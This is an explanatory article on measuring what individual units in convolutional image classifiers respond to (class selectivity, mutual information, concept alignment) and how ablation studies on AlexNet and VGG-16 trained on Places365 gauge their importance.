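# Class selectivity, class correlation and concept alignment of units in convolutional networks, and what they say about ablation

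## Units in a scene-recognition network and the question of which ones matter

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that sorts images into classes by passing them through layers of small pattern detectors, called units, which are tuned by training on examples. One layer may hold hundreds of units. Some respond to a colour or a texture, others to beds, lamps or aeroplanes. Researchers commonly describe a unit with three measures: class selectivity (how much more strongly it responds to one class of image than to the rest), class correlation (how closely its response follows the probability the network gives to a class) and concept alignment (how well the region where it responds overlaps a labelled object or texture). All three describe what a unit responds to, but researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether they also show how much the network relies on it. The usual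 test of that reliance is ablation, which means removing the unit and seeing what the network gets wrong.

### From pixels to class probabilities

An image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer slides a set of filters, which are small blocks of learned weights, across these grids. At each position, the layer multiplies each filter's weights by the numbers underneath, sums the products and adds another learned number, the bias. The result is high where the image resembles the pattern in the weights. The results from all positions form a new grid, the filter's feature map, which shows where the pattern occurs and how strongly.

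The layer then applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone. (The "unit" in that name has nothing to do with units in the sense used here.) For unit u at position p, the whole step is

a_u(p) = max(0, b_u + Σ_c Σ_d w_u(c, d) · h_c(p + d))

where h_c is the c-th incoming grid, d runs over the cells the filter covers, w_u holds the weights and b_u is the bias. Take a filter one row high with the weights −1 and +1 and no bias. On a row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 80, 80 it gives 0, 70, 0, which marks the step from dark to bright. On the mirror image, 80, 80, 10, 10, the sums are 0, −70, 0, and the ReLU turns them into three zeros, so this filter picks out edges of one direction only. After a ReLU no activation is negative, and zero is the natural reading for "pattern absent". Both the formula for class selectivity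 and the habit of removing a unit by setting it to zero lean on this.

Each convolutional layer after the first takes the previous layer's feature maps as input, so its patterns are combinations of simpler ones. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. A unit in a higher layer therefore draws on a larger part of the image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured the size of this part by covering small patches of an image at about 5,000 places and recording how much each unit's activation changed. In the network they tested, the region that affected a unit was about 18 pixels across after the first layer and about 72 after the fifth, where the architecture allows 195.

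What the units respond to also changes with depth. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), human raters checked short descriptions of units in a network with five convolutional layers. They accepted a colour as the description for 36 of the 96 units in the first layer and an object for 2. In the fifth layer, they accepted a colour for 12 of the 256 units and an object for 114.

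After the last convolutional layer come fully connected layers, in which every incoming number feeds every outgoing one. The final layer produces one score z_k for each class k, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The class probabilities are all positive and sum to one. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and its accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly.

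### What counts as a unit

The running example is AlexNet, introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). It has 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. Each conv5 filter produces a 13 × 13 feature map, so conv5 outputs 256 × 13 × 13 = 43,264 numbers per image.

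A unit is one filter together with its entire feature map, so conv5 has 256 units rather than 43,264, because each filter applies the same weights at all 169 positions. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) follows this convention and removes a whole feature map at a time. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) likewise writes a unit's activation as a function of the image and the position. Measures that need one number per image usually take the average over positions, but some tests take the peak. The two can rank images differently, since a small lamp in the corner of a photograph gives a unit that detects lamps a high peak and a low average.

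Two other designs recur in this literature. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, has 512 units, each with a 14 × 14 map. ResNet is a family of deeper networks in which shortcuts add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. The versions discussed here have 18, 50 or 152 layers.

### Places365 and ImageNet

Each network learned from one of two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet or Places365. The version of ImageNet used here has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, each image centred on one object. Places365 sorts photographs into 365 classes by the kind of place they show, such as a bedroom, ski resort, waterfall or hangar. It has 1,803,460 training images, with between 3,068 and 5,000 per class (Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues, 2018, *Places*).

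Accuracy is measured on the validation set, which contains images not used in training. Published sources disagree about the size of this set for Places365. The *Places* article reports 50 images per class, while Bau and colleagues report 100, or 36,500 across the 365 classes. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, repeats the figure of 50 in its description but lists 36,500 validation images. The larger figure is almost certainly right for the released data.

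AlexNet trained on Places365 gives the right class for about 53% of validation images, against 0.27% for guessing. The right class is among its five most probable answers for about 83%. Part of the gap between 53% and 83% comes from the labels. Zhou and colleagues point out that many photographs of places fit more than one label, and a picture labelled "cafeteria" may pass equally well for a restaurant. When removing a unit lowers the accuracy on one class, some of the new errors may therefore be near-synonyms of the right answer.

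### Object detectors without object labels

A scene network makes a good test case because its training labels name scenes, such as "bedroom", rather than the objects in them, such as beds. A unit for dogs is unsurprising in a network trained on ImageNet, because the training labels include dogs.

Scenes also avoid a difficulty that arises with object classes. In their 2014 paper, Zhou and colleagues argue that it is unclear what parts a network should use to recognise an object. People have words for the eyes and mouth of a face, but a quite different division might serve recognition just as well. The parts of a bedroom, such as a bed, a lamp, a side table and walls, have names, recur in other scenes and can stand almost anywhere in the room. If a unit represents one of them, a human observer can tell.

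The same team tested whether objects matter to the network's answers by deleting them one by one from correctly classified photographs in which people had outlined every object. Each time, they removed the object whose loss least reduced the score of the correct class, and they stopped when the network's answer became wrong. The bed remained at the end in 87% of bedroom photographs, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. In bookstore photographs, the bookcase remained in 96%.

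The scene-recognition network had AlexNet's architecture and was trained on Places205, an earlier set of 205 scene classes. For each unit, paid annotators saw the 60 image regions that activated it most, named the common theme and marked the regions that did not fit. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, with each of the six responding most to a different type of lamp. A network with the same architecture trained on ImageNet, which has many animal classes, had 15 units that responded to dogs.

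Bau and colleagues describe an especially clear case in a VGG-16 network trained on Places365, where unit 150 of conv5_3 responds to aeroplanes although no class label mentions them. Five of the classes relate to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but their images do not always contain an aeroplane. The team tested the unit on ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen, by checking whether its peak activation exceeded a fixed threshold. This test separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from its other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which weights the two groups equally so that chance is 50%.

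In the 2014 network, 115 of the 256 units detected no object that the annotators could name. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether these units result from incomplete learning or represent textures and parts that the network also uses. Across object classes, the number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appears in scene photographs, and of 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it is the most informative object. The network therefore tends to have more units for objects that help to tell scenes apart, which gives some support to the view that object detectors contribute to scene recognition. But these correlations compare kinds of object, so they don't show what any particular lamp unit contributes.

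### Why not simply remove every unit

Bau and colleagues note that a unit that activates on trees might match them through a spurious correlation, or might play a causal part in how the network handles trees. Removing the unit tests directly whether the network depends on it. One forces the unit's output to zero, runs the validation set through the network again and counts the new errors. This takes a separate run for each unit, whereas a single run of the intact network gives the activations of all units.

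Removing each of the 256 units in AlexNet's conv5 in turn and testing the network on the 36,500 validation images of Places365 takes 256 × 36,500 = 9,344,000 image evaluations, plus one run of the intact network for comparison. Recording the activity of all 256 units takes 36,500 evaluations, one per image. The table extends the calculation and gives times for a machine that processes 1,000 images a second, a round figure chosen for illustration.

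| Task | Runs over the validation set | Image evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the activity of all units | 1 | 36,500 | 37 seconds |
| Remove each conv5 unit in turn | 256 | 9,344,000 | 2.6 hours |
| Remove each unit of conv1 to conv5 in turn | 1,376 | 50,224,000 | 14 hours |
| Remove each pair of conv5 units | 32,640 | 1,191,360,000 | 13.8 days |

Two and a half hours is too little time to justify a substitute for removal. A careful programmer can shorten even that by storing conv5's output for every image and rerunning only the layers above it, since removing a conv5 unit changes nothing below conv5. This saves less for early layers, where nearly the whole network has to run again. The time also multiplies when a study covers many networks (Morcos and colleagues compared 200 in one experiment), and judging by the last row, it soon becomes impractical for groups of units.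 Class selectivity and class correlation can both be computed from the single run in the first row. Concept alignment needs images with labelled regions, which may mean a run over a different collection, but that run also covers every unit.

The second, and probably stronger, reason to measure a unit's activity is that removing the unit shows only how much accuracy is lost, overall and for classes such as bedrooms and youth hostels. It doesn't show what in the picture the unit responded to, so a reader has to guess that the common element is a bed. A measure that names a class or a concept supplies this description. If the same measure also predicted the losses, a researcher could learn from a unit's activity both what the unit is for and whether the network's accuracy depends on it. If it didn't, much of the work that explains networks by showing their most interpretable units would be describing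 units the network could do without.

### The disagreement of 2018

Both sides of the dispute report Spearman's rank correlation between a measure and the damage from removing units. It replaces each value with its rank and runs from +1, when the two rankings agree completely, through 0, when they are unrelated, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. If three units have selectivities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1, 2 and 30 percentage points respectively, the correlation is +1, because only the order counts. Swapping the last two accuracy drops lowers the correlation to 0.5.

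Morcos and colleagues, then at DeepMind, concluded that class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance, and that a network may not need highly selective units to perform well. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), a group at MIT and Harvard, replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They accepted the finding for accuracy over all classes, but held that selectivity is a reasonably good predictor of importance when importance is measured by the drop in accuracy on the worst-affected class. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), two of whom were on the DeepMind team, returned to the question that November in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. They agreed that selectivity is related to importance by this measure, but called the relation relatively weak because many highly selective units were still unimportant.

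## What removing a unit measures

Removing one unit changes the network's accuracy on all 365 scene classes, mostly by very little. The unit's apparent importance depends on how we summarise those changes.

### The procedure

The experimenter runs the validation images through the network twice, first with the network intact and then with the output of unit u set to zero at every position of its feature map. The first run gives A_k, the percentage of class-k images that the network classifies correctly, and the second gives A_k(−u). The experimenter does not retrain the network between runs, because retraining would let the remaining units compensate for the loss of u.

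Each unit in a convolutional layer sums contributions from all incoming maps, so zeroing one map removes one term from each sum. After conv5 in AlexNet, pooling shrinks each 13 × 13 map to 6 × 6, so the first fully connected layer receives 256 × 36 = 9,216 numbers. Removing a conv5 unit sets 36 of them to zero.

Zhou and colleagues remove a unit by setting its weights and bias to zero, while Morcos and colleagues fix its activation. In a plain AlexNet the result is the same, because the ReLU outputs zero when its input is zero. The two methods can differ in a network with batch normalisation, which subtracts a unit's average value μ in training, divides by its standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds another, β. If this step follows the filter, a zeroed filter produces the constant β − γμ/σ, which can still be nonzero after the ReLU. Fixing the activation is therefore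 the better way to repeat the experiment on such a network.

### Three ways to summarise the damage

The class accuracy drop is the loss on one class, in percentage points:

d_k(u) = A_k − A_k(−u)

Each unit has one such value per class, so 365 in a Places365 network. The overall accuracy drop is the loss over all images. When every class has the same number of validation images, it equals the average of the class accuracy drops:

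D(u) = (1/365) Σ_k d_k(u)

The max class accuracy drop is the largest of the 365 values:

M(u) = max_k d_k(u)

All three are net figures. A class with ten newly misclassified images and eight newly correct ones has the same drop as a class with two newly misclassified images and no newly correct ones.

The maximum drop in class accuracy doesn't show how many classes a unit affects. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy by 20 points on each of ten classes gets the same score as one whose removal lowers it by 20 points on a single class. The drop is also limited by the intact network's accuracy. A class that the intact network gets right 15% of the time can't lose more than 15 points, however much its recognition depends on the unit.

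### The bed unit and the waterfall unit

In the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues trained on Places365, unit 115 of conv5 responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on the validation images only slightly, from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 moves the average by 23/365 = 0.06 points. The bedroom loss adds another 0.04. Even a unit whose removal took one class from 100% to zero would lower overall accuracy by only 0.27 points, if the other classes stayed as they were. One can also run the sum backwards. An overall drop of 0.2 points means that the 365 class drops add up to 73 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms supply 38 of these, which leaves a net loss of about 0.1 points for each of the other 363 classes. (The published accuracies are rounded, so the true total could be anything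 from about 37 to 110.)

The same network has a unit that responds to waterfalls. Removing it lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also hurt fountains and hot springs. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background mattered most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little in common except lettering on a plain surface. A list of the damaged classes can therefore hint at what a unit detects, but someone still has to look at the pictures.

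Removing a single unit often harms at least one class while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues removed the units of three convolutional layers one at a time, and no removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. In conv5, removing any one of more than half of the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points.

### How large a drop chance can produce

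The maximum is the largest of 365 drops in class accuracy, each measured on a modest number of photographs, so it reflects chance as well as damage. Suppose removing a unit doesn't change any class's accuracy on average. It still shifts the scores slightly, which can flip a photograph from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when two classes are nearly tied. If every image has a 1% chance of flipping each way and each class has 100 images, the net drop in a class has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.02) = 1.4 points. Most classes move by two points or less, but the largest of the 365 drops averages about 4.5 points and is 4 or more about 95% of the time.

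The table gives the max class accuracy drop to expect from removing a harmless unit in a network with 365 classes, if images change independently. This drop is roughly three standard deviations. With n images per class, and a chance f that an image changes from right to wrong and the same chance of the reverse, one standard deviation is 100 × √(2f/n) percentage points.

| Images per class | 1% tip each way | 3% tip each way |
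|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 points | 11 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 7 points |
| 200 | 3 points | 5 points |

The number of validation images therefore matters. Zhou and colleagues report 200 per class for Places, while Bau and colleagues report 100. Zhou and colleagues also report fewer training images, 1.6 million, so they may have split the dataset differently. The youth hostel loss is 46 images if the class had 200 validation images, and 23 if it had 100.

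Losses of 23 and 50 points are far too large for chance on either count. The claim that more than half of conv5 units, when removed individually, lower accuracy on some class by over 10 points is a little less secure. For a harmless unit's largest class loss to average 10 points, about 11% of images would have to change from right to wrong, and as many from wrong to right, with 200 images per class, or between 5% and 6% each way with 100. That seems a lot for one unit out of 256, but the paper gives only net changes, so readers can't check. Classes such as bedroom, hotel room and youth hostel probably also have more near-ties than most, and the largest loss will tend to occur in classes like these.

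As a rough check, if only chance were at work, the largest gain in any class would be about as big as the largest loss. Zhou and colleagues found that some classes improved after a unit was removed, but they describe the gains as slight and the classes as unrelated to what the unit detects. The losses were much larger, which suggests that they reflect real damage and that the gains are noise.

Noise does more harm to rankings. Units whose true worst loss is 1 or 2 points all get scores of 3 to 5, in an order determined by chance. This pulls any rank correlation between the max class accuracy drop and another measure towards zero, even if the other measure is perfect.

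One remedy is to choose the worst class on one set of images and measure its loss on another. Bau and colleagues similarly ranked units on training images, then tested the effect of removing them on validation images. Another remedy is a significance test. Kousar and Zia (2026) removed whole blocks of layers from image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* and used McNemar's test. It uses only the images whose classification changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, and tests whether the split between losses and gains is too uneven to be explained by chance. They also applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. With 365 classes to compare, a class would have to lose at least 14 images and gain none for its loss to be significant at the usual 5% level. That is a drop in accuracy of 14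 percentage points with 100 images per class, or 7 with 200.

### Balanced single-class accuracy

Class accuracy looks only at photographs that belong to the class. If a removal made the network answer "bedroom" far too often, accuracy on bedrooms would rise, and the class accuracy drop would wrongly suggest an improvement. Bau and colleagues avoid this by scoring each class against everything else with the balanced accuracy that they also used for the aeroplane unit:

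B_k = ½ × (percentage of class-k images assigned to k + percentage of other images not assigned to k)

A network that never answers "ski resort" gets every ski resort wrong and every other photograph right, so it scores ½ × (0 + 100) = 50%. A network that always answers "ski resort" also scores 50%, so chance is 50% whatever the number of classes. Without the equal weighting, the network that never answers "ski resort" would be right on about 364 of every 365 photographs and score 99.7%.

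The intact VGG-16 of Bau and colleagues has a balanced accuracy of 81.4% on ski resorts, but it recognises only about 63% of them if its most probable class counts as its answer and it seldom mistakes another place for a ski resort. Balanced accuracy also roughly halves losses when false alarms hardly change, so a 23-point drop in class accuracy becomes a drop of about 11.5 points. A reader therefore has to double the later paper's losses before comparing them with the earlier paper's.

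In practice, the score depends mostly on missed photographs. With 100 images per class, one missed ski resort lowers the score by half a point, as much as 364 false alarms would. The correction matters mainly when an intervention disrupts the network so badly that it gives the same answer for a large share of all images. This is more likely when an experimenter removes hundreds of units than when they remove one.

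### Zero, the mean or something else

Removing a unit means replacing its output with some value, and zero is only one option. Morcos and colleagues compared zeros with the unit's mean activation over the training set, computed separately for each position in the feature map. They removed more and more units from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Zeros did significantly less damage, so they used zeros in all their other experiments.

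This result is surprising because the mean is, on average, a closer substitute for the activation than zero is. If a constant c replaces an activation, the average squared error is the variance of the activation plus (mean − c)², which is smallest when c is the mean. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) predicts that substituting the mean changes the network's loss less than substituting zero, the opposite of what Morcos's group found. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives conditions under which the mean is the best constant. One condition is that small changes to the unit's activation no longer improve the loss, which is only approximately true in a trained network.

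The distribution of a ReLU unit's activity may explain the discrepancy. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on 5% of images and 0 on the rest, for a mean of 0.5. Replacing its output with zero gives an average squared error of 5, and replacing it with the mean gives slightly less, 4.75. But zero is exactly right on 95% of images, while the mean is never exactly right. When many units are ablated, each one set to its mean adds a small false signal to every image. Accuracy depends on how many images are classified correctly, not on squared error, so setting units to zero could well preserve it better.

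A later pruning experiment found the opposite, that replacing units with their mean activity did less damage than setting them to zero. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache, 2025) removed half of the hidden units in the fully connected layers of DeiT-Base, a transformer that classifies images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 81.73% to 26.04% when the units were dropped, but only to 66.40% when their means were put in their place. The experiment removed the units whose activity varied least. Such a unit outputs nearly the same number for every image, so the mean is almost exactly right for it, and the layers above have come to rely on that constant. Morcos's group did not select units this way, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that zero suits units that are usually silent and the mean suits units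 that are always on.

Work on language models supports this reading. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the damage from setting units to zero with the damage from setting them to their mean, across seven models. In five of them, where mean activations are close to zero, the two sets of results correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, an older model whose means often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541. A ReLU unit that ever responds has a mean above zero, so the choice of replacement value can matter in a scene network too.

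*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) also tested replacing a unit's output with its most common value. Doing this to half of the attention units in an image transformer reduced accuracy from 80% to about 48%, and using zero or the mean instead made no significant difference. Replacing the outputs with the units' responses to random pixels was worse, at 39%. Most of these units have values distributed symmetrically around zero, so the three constants are nearly the same. For a ReLU unit that is silent most of the time, the most common value is zero, which is a fair argument for the usual practice of zeroing. Zeroing also remains common in convolutional networks. For example, *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) describes removal this way.

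Transformer researchers now largely distrust ablation that sets a component's activation to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends the mean or a value taken from another input, because these keep the network closer to its usual activity. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two kinds of damage, deletion and spoofing, and only deletion shows what the component contributes. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm caused when the replacement value passes on false information, or a combination of signals that did not occur in training.

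To keep spoofing low, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output. They tested this in GPT-2 on sentences where the model has to supply the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 33% as much damage as the mean and 11% as much as zero, so most of the apparent importance under zero came from the choice of zero. GPT-2's components do not end in a ReLU, so these ratios do not apply to scene networks, but researchers could run the same search for a convolutional unit.

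The choice of replacement value matters more when more of the network is replaced. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero, the mean and a value from another input gave results within seven points of each other when the experiment removed the parts a prediction depends on. When it kept only those parts and replaced everything else, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with values from other inputs. The difference is probably small in most cases when only one unit is removed, but a careful study would still report results for both zero and the mean, which requires a second run.

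A more basic doubt is whether the damage reflects what the component computed, since any disturbance of the same size in the same place might do as much harm. Kousar and Zia tested this by replacing a block's output with its mean and then, for comparison, making a change of equal size with its channels shuffled, so that it was unrelated to what the block computed. In MambaVision-T, an image classifier that combines two kinds of layer, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost the same amount. In DeiT-Small, a plain transformer, the effects of the two changes differed significantly in seven of twelve layers, by up to 8.75 points, and the shuffled change did more harm in two of those seven.

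Removing the bed unit hurts the classification of bedrooms and youth hostels rather than of classes at random, but this pattern alone cannot rule out that these images were classified worse because the change to the network was large. Zeroing a unit changes the network most on the images where the unit was most active. An equally large disturbance to other units, on the same photographs and at the same positions, would also fall mainly on rooms with beds. The experiment in this literature closest to such a control is one where Zhou and colleagues removed random directions instead of units, and they found that removing units caused larger losses in single classes.

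## Class selectivity

Removing the bed unit harmed the classification of bedrooms and youth hostels most, so one would expect the unit to respond more strongly to those classes than to others. Class selectivity expresses this difference as a single number.

### The index and how to compute it

Let μ_max be a unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest its mean activation across all the other classes. Morcos and colleagues define the unit's class selectivity as

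S = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

S is 0 if the unit's mean activation is the same for every class, and 1 if the unit is active for one class only. When S is 0.5, the mean for the top class is three times the mean for the other classes, and when S is 0.9, it is 19 times.

For a unit in a Places365 network, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the images through the network and, for each image, average the unit's feature map over all positions.
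2. Average these numbers within each class, which gives 365 class means.
3. Find the class with the highest mean. This is μ_max.
4. Average the other 364 class means to get μ_rest, and put both numbers into the formula.

Suppose a network has three classes, and a unit's mean activation is 2.0 on bedrooms, 1.2 on hotel rooms and 0.1 on waterfalls. The last two average 0.65, so S = 1.35/2.65 = 0.51.

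Zhou and colleagues apply the same formula to every class k in turn, comparing its mean with the mean for all classes except k:

s_k = (μ_k − μ_−k) / (μ_k + μ_−k)

The unit in the example scores 0.51 for bedrooms, 0.07 for hotel rooms and −0.88 for waterfalls. A negative value means that the unit responds less to that class than to the others on average, and most classes have negative values if the unit is at all selective. The values for individual classes range from −1 to 1. Zhou's group gives the range as 0 to 1, but that holds only for the largest value, which they use as the unit's overall score. When classes have equal numbers of images, the largest value always belongs to the class with the highest mean, so it equals S.

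Doubling a unit's output doubles both means and leaves S unchanged, so a unit with very small outputs can score as high as one with the largest outputs in its layer. Adding a constant to the output, however, changes S. A unit that outputs 5 on bedrooms and 0 elsewhere scores 1, but one that outputs 15 on bedrooms and 10 elsewhere scores 0.2. The two units carry the same information, because the next layer's bias can cancel the constant 10.

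### An index from neuroscience

Morcos's group adapted the index from systems neuroscience, where researchers have long used similar ones, for example to measure how strongly cells in a macaque's visual cortex prefer one direction of movement. The original form usually compares two conditions. *A Bayes-Markov Neuromorphic Model of Cortical Orientation Selectivity* (2026), a simulation of such cells, compares a cell's response to its preferred orientation with its response to the perpendicular one. A score near 1 then means that the cell hardly responds to the alternative. In an image classifier, the second term is an average over hundreds of classes, so a strong response to a few of them barely raises that average.

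The formula also needs activations that are never negative. If the two means were 0.3 and −0.2, S would be 0.5/0.1 = 5, and if they were 0.2 and −0.2, the denominator would be zero. Neuroscientists meet this problem when they measure responses as changes from a baseline. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors*, a study of neurons in the visual system, reports values above 1 as 1 and values below −1 as −1. The Bayes-Markov simulation instead shifts and rescales its responses from the range −1 to 1 into the range 0 to 1 before computing the index. This keeps the index within bounds but also changes it, because the shift adds a constant to every response.

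The difficulty doesn't arise in networks with ReLUs as long as the researcher records activations after the ReLU, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) do in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. Scores computed from activations recorded before the ReLU can be meaningless.

### Silent and nearly silent units

Some units output zero for every image, and for these dead units the formula gives 0/0. Leavitt and Morcos needed a defined value because they trained networks to be more or less selective, so they added 0.0000001 to the denominator, which makes the score 0. Morcos's group also scores dead units as 0, the same as units that respond equally to every class. Removing a dead unit changes nothing, so in any comparison with ablation, dead units add points with low selectivity and no damage. This makes selectivity look like a better guide to damage than it is among working units.

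Nearly silent units cause the opposite error. A unit that fires (outputs more than zero) on only one of 36,500 images, 100 from each of 365 classes, scores 1. A unit that fires at random can also score high. Suppose it fires at strength 1 on one image in every thousand. It then fires on about 36 images, and most likely some class contains two of them. That class has a mean of 0.02, against about 0.001 for the rest, so S is about 0.91. If the unit fires at random on one image in a hundred, the class with the most will probably have five, and S is about 0.67.

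In neuroscience, *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* excludes an index value when the total activity used to compute it is very low, or when its 95% confidence interval is wider than 0.66. A similar rule would suit convolutional networks. Another safeguard is to find the top class on one half of the images and compute the index on the other half.

### Three imaginary units

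Even with unlimited images, units that behave very differently can have nearly the same selectivity. Consider three units in a network with 365 equally frequent classes:

- Unit A fires at strength 1 on every image of one class and is otherwise silent. Its means are 1 and 0, so S = 1.
- Unit B fires at strength 1 on every image of ten classes. The top class has a mean of 1, and the other 364 have a mean of 9/364 = 0.025, so S = 0.95.
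- Unit C fires at strength 1 on 5% of the images of one class and never on any other. Its means are 0.05 and 0, so S = 1.

Unit A would be a perfect detector of its class. Unit B's activation doesn't distinguish bedrooms from the other nine classes it responds to, yet its score is only 0.05 lower. Unit C doesn't fire for 95% of the images in its class but still gets the maximum score, because both terms of the formula shrink together when a unit fires rarely.

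Unit B's score depends on how many classes the dataset has. If a unit responds equally to m classes out of K and to no others, the formula simplifies to

S = (K − m) / (K + m − 2)

| Classes the unit responds to | 10 classes in total | 365 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 50 | – | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 100 | – | 0.57 | 0.82 |

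The index depends mainly on the share of classes a unit fires on. A unit that fires equally on half of the classes scores 0.38 with ten classes and 0.33 with 365. If it fires equally on five of 365 classes, it scores 0.98. Morcos's group used the index on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000. The same score therefore describes units that respond to many more classes on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so only comparisons within a dataset are safe. The group's finding that selectivity rises with depth in both networks is such a comparison. The index remains in use, for example in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), which follows it through the training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

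### Mutual information as an alternative

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low selectivity. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation a reduces the uncertainty about the class k of an image:

I = Σ_a Σ_k p(a, k) · log₂ [ p(a, k) / (p(a) p(k)) ]

The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of 365 equally frequent classes takes 8.5 bits. The table applies both measures to the imaginary units and to a fourth that fires on every image from 183 of the 365 classes.

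| Unit | Class selectivity | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| A: all images of one class | 1.00 | 0.027 bits |
| B: all images of ten classes | 0.95 | 0.18 bits |
| C: 5% of the images of one class | 1.00 | 0.001 bits |
| All images of 183 classes | 0.33 | 1.0 bits |

Mutual information distinguishes A from C, which selectivity can't do. It also favours the broadest unit, because a response that halves the list of candidate classes gives more information, on average, than one that almost always rules out only bedrooms. But it doesn't show which class a unit responds to. It is also harder to compute for real units, whose activations are continuous, because the usual estimate requires sorting them into bins and depends on the bin width.

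Class selectivity and mutual information can move in opposite directions in real networks too. Morcos's group found that training with batch normalisation made units less selective but increased their mutual information. The constant that batch normalisation adds before the ReLU may partly explain this. When the constant is positive, it keeps a unit active on more images, which lowers its selectivity and preserves differences that the ReLU would otherwise cut off. Mutual information was also generally a poor guide to the damage from ablation, so the choice of measure made little difference to the group's main conclusion.

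### Selective units as detectors

Other researchers judge selectivity from the images that activate a unit most. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) even uses the name "class selectivity index" for a score based on these images' class labels, weighted by how strongly each image activates the unit. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses the language model GPT-5.4 to judge whether a single visual feature explains all of a unit's top images. A score based on class labels would reveal the fault in unit B, whose top images come from ten classes, but would miss the fault in unit C. Unit C would fire on at least 150 images of its class in the Places365 training set, enough to fill a list of the top 60.

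Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several such measures on the same units. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. Units in fc6 and fc7, which are fully connected layers, give one number per image instead of a feature map. For each unit, the team computed class selectivity and precision, meaning the share of the 60 images with the highest activations that belong to the most common class among them. They also tested how well each unit would work as a detector if any activation above a threshold counted as a detection.

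In fc7, 1,487 units, about two thirds of those tested, had a selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The formula for unit B helps explain the gap, because with 1,000 classes a unit can respond equally to as many as 53 of them and still have a selectivity above 0.9.

Unit 1199 of fc6 is an unreliable detector of monarch butterflies despite its high scores on both measures, a selectivity of 0.92 and a precision of 0.98. Of its 60 strongest images, 59 show monarchs, but a threshold that admits only those 60 images finds only 5% of the collection's 1,241 monarchs. The unit does not activate at all on 72 monarch photographs. The threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else is lower, and by the paper's count, more than 99% of the images above it are not monarchs.

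No unit in the three layers responded more strongly to every image of one class than to any image of any other class. The closest was unit 255 of fc7, also for monarchs, but only 8% of the monarch images activated it more strongly than every image of the other classes. The standard is demanding, but the same research group had earlier found units that met it in small networks trained to remember lists of words.

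The team then examined the units that network dissection had identified as the best bus detectors in three networks. The unit in a VGG-16 trained on Places365 had a selectivity of 0.82 for buses, but only about half of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed a bus.

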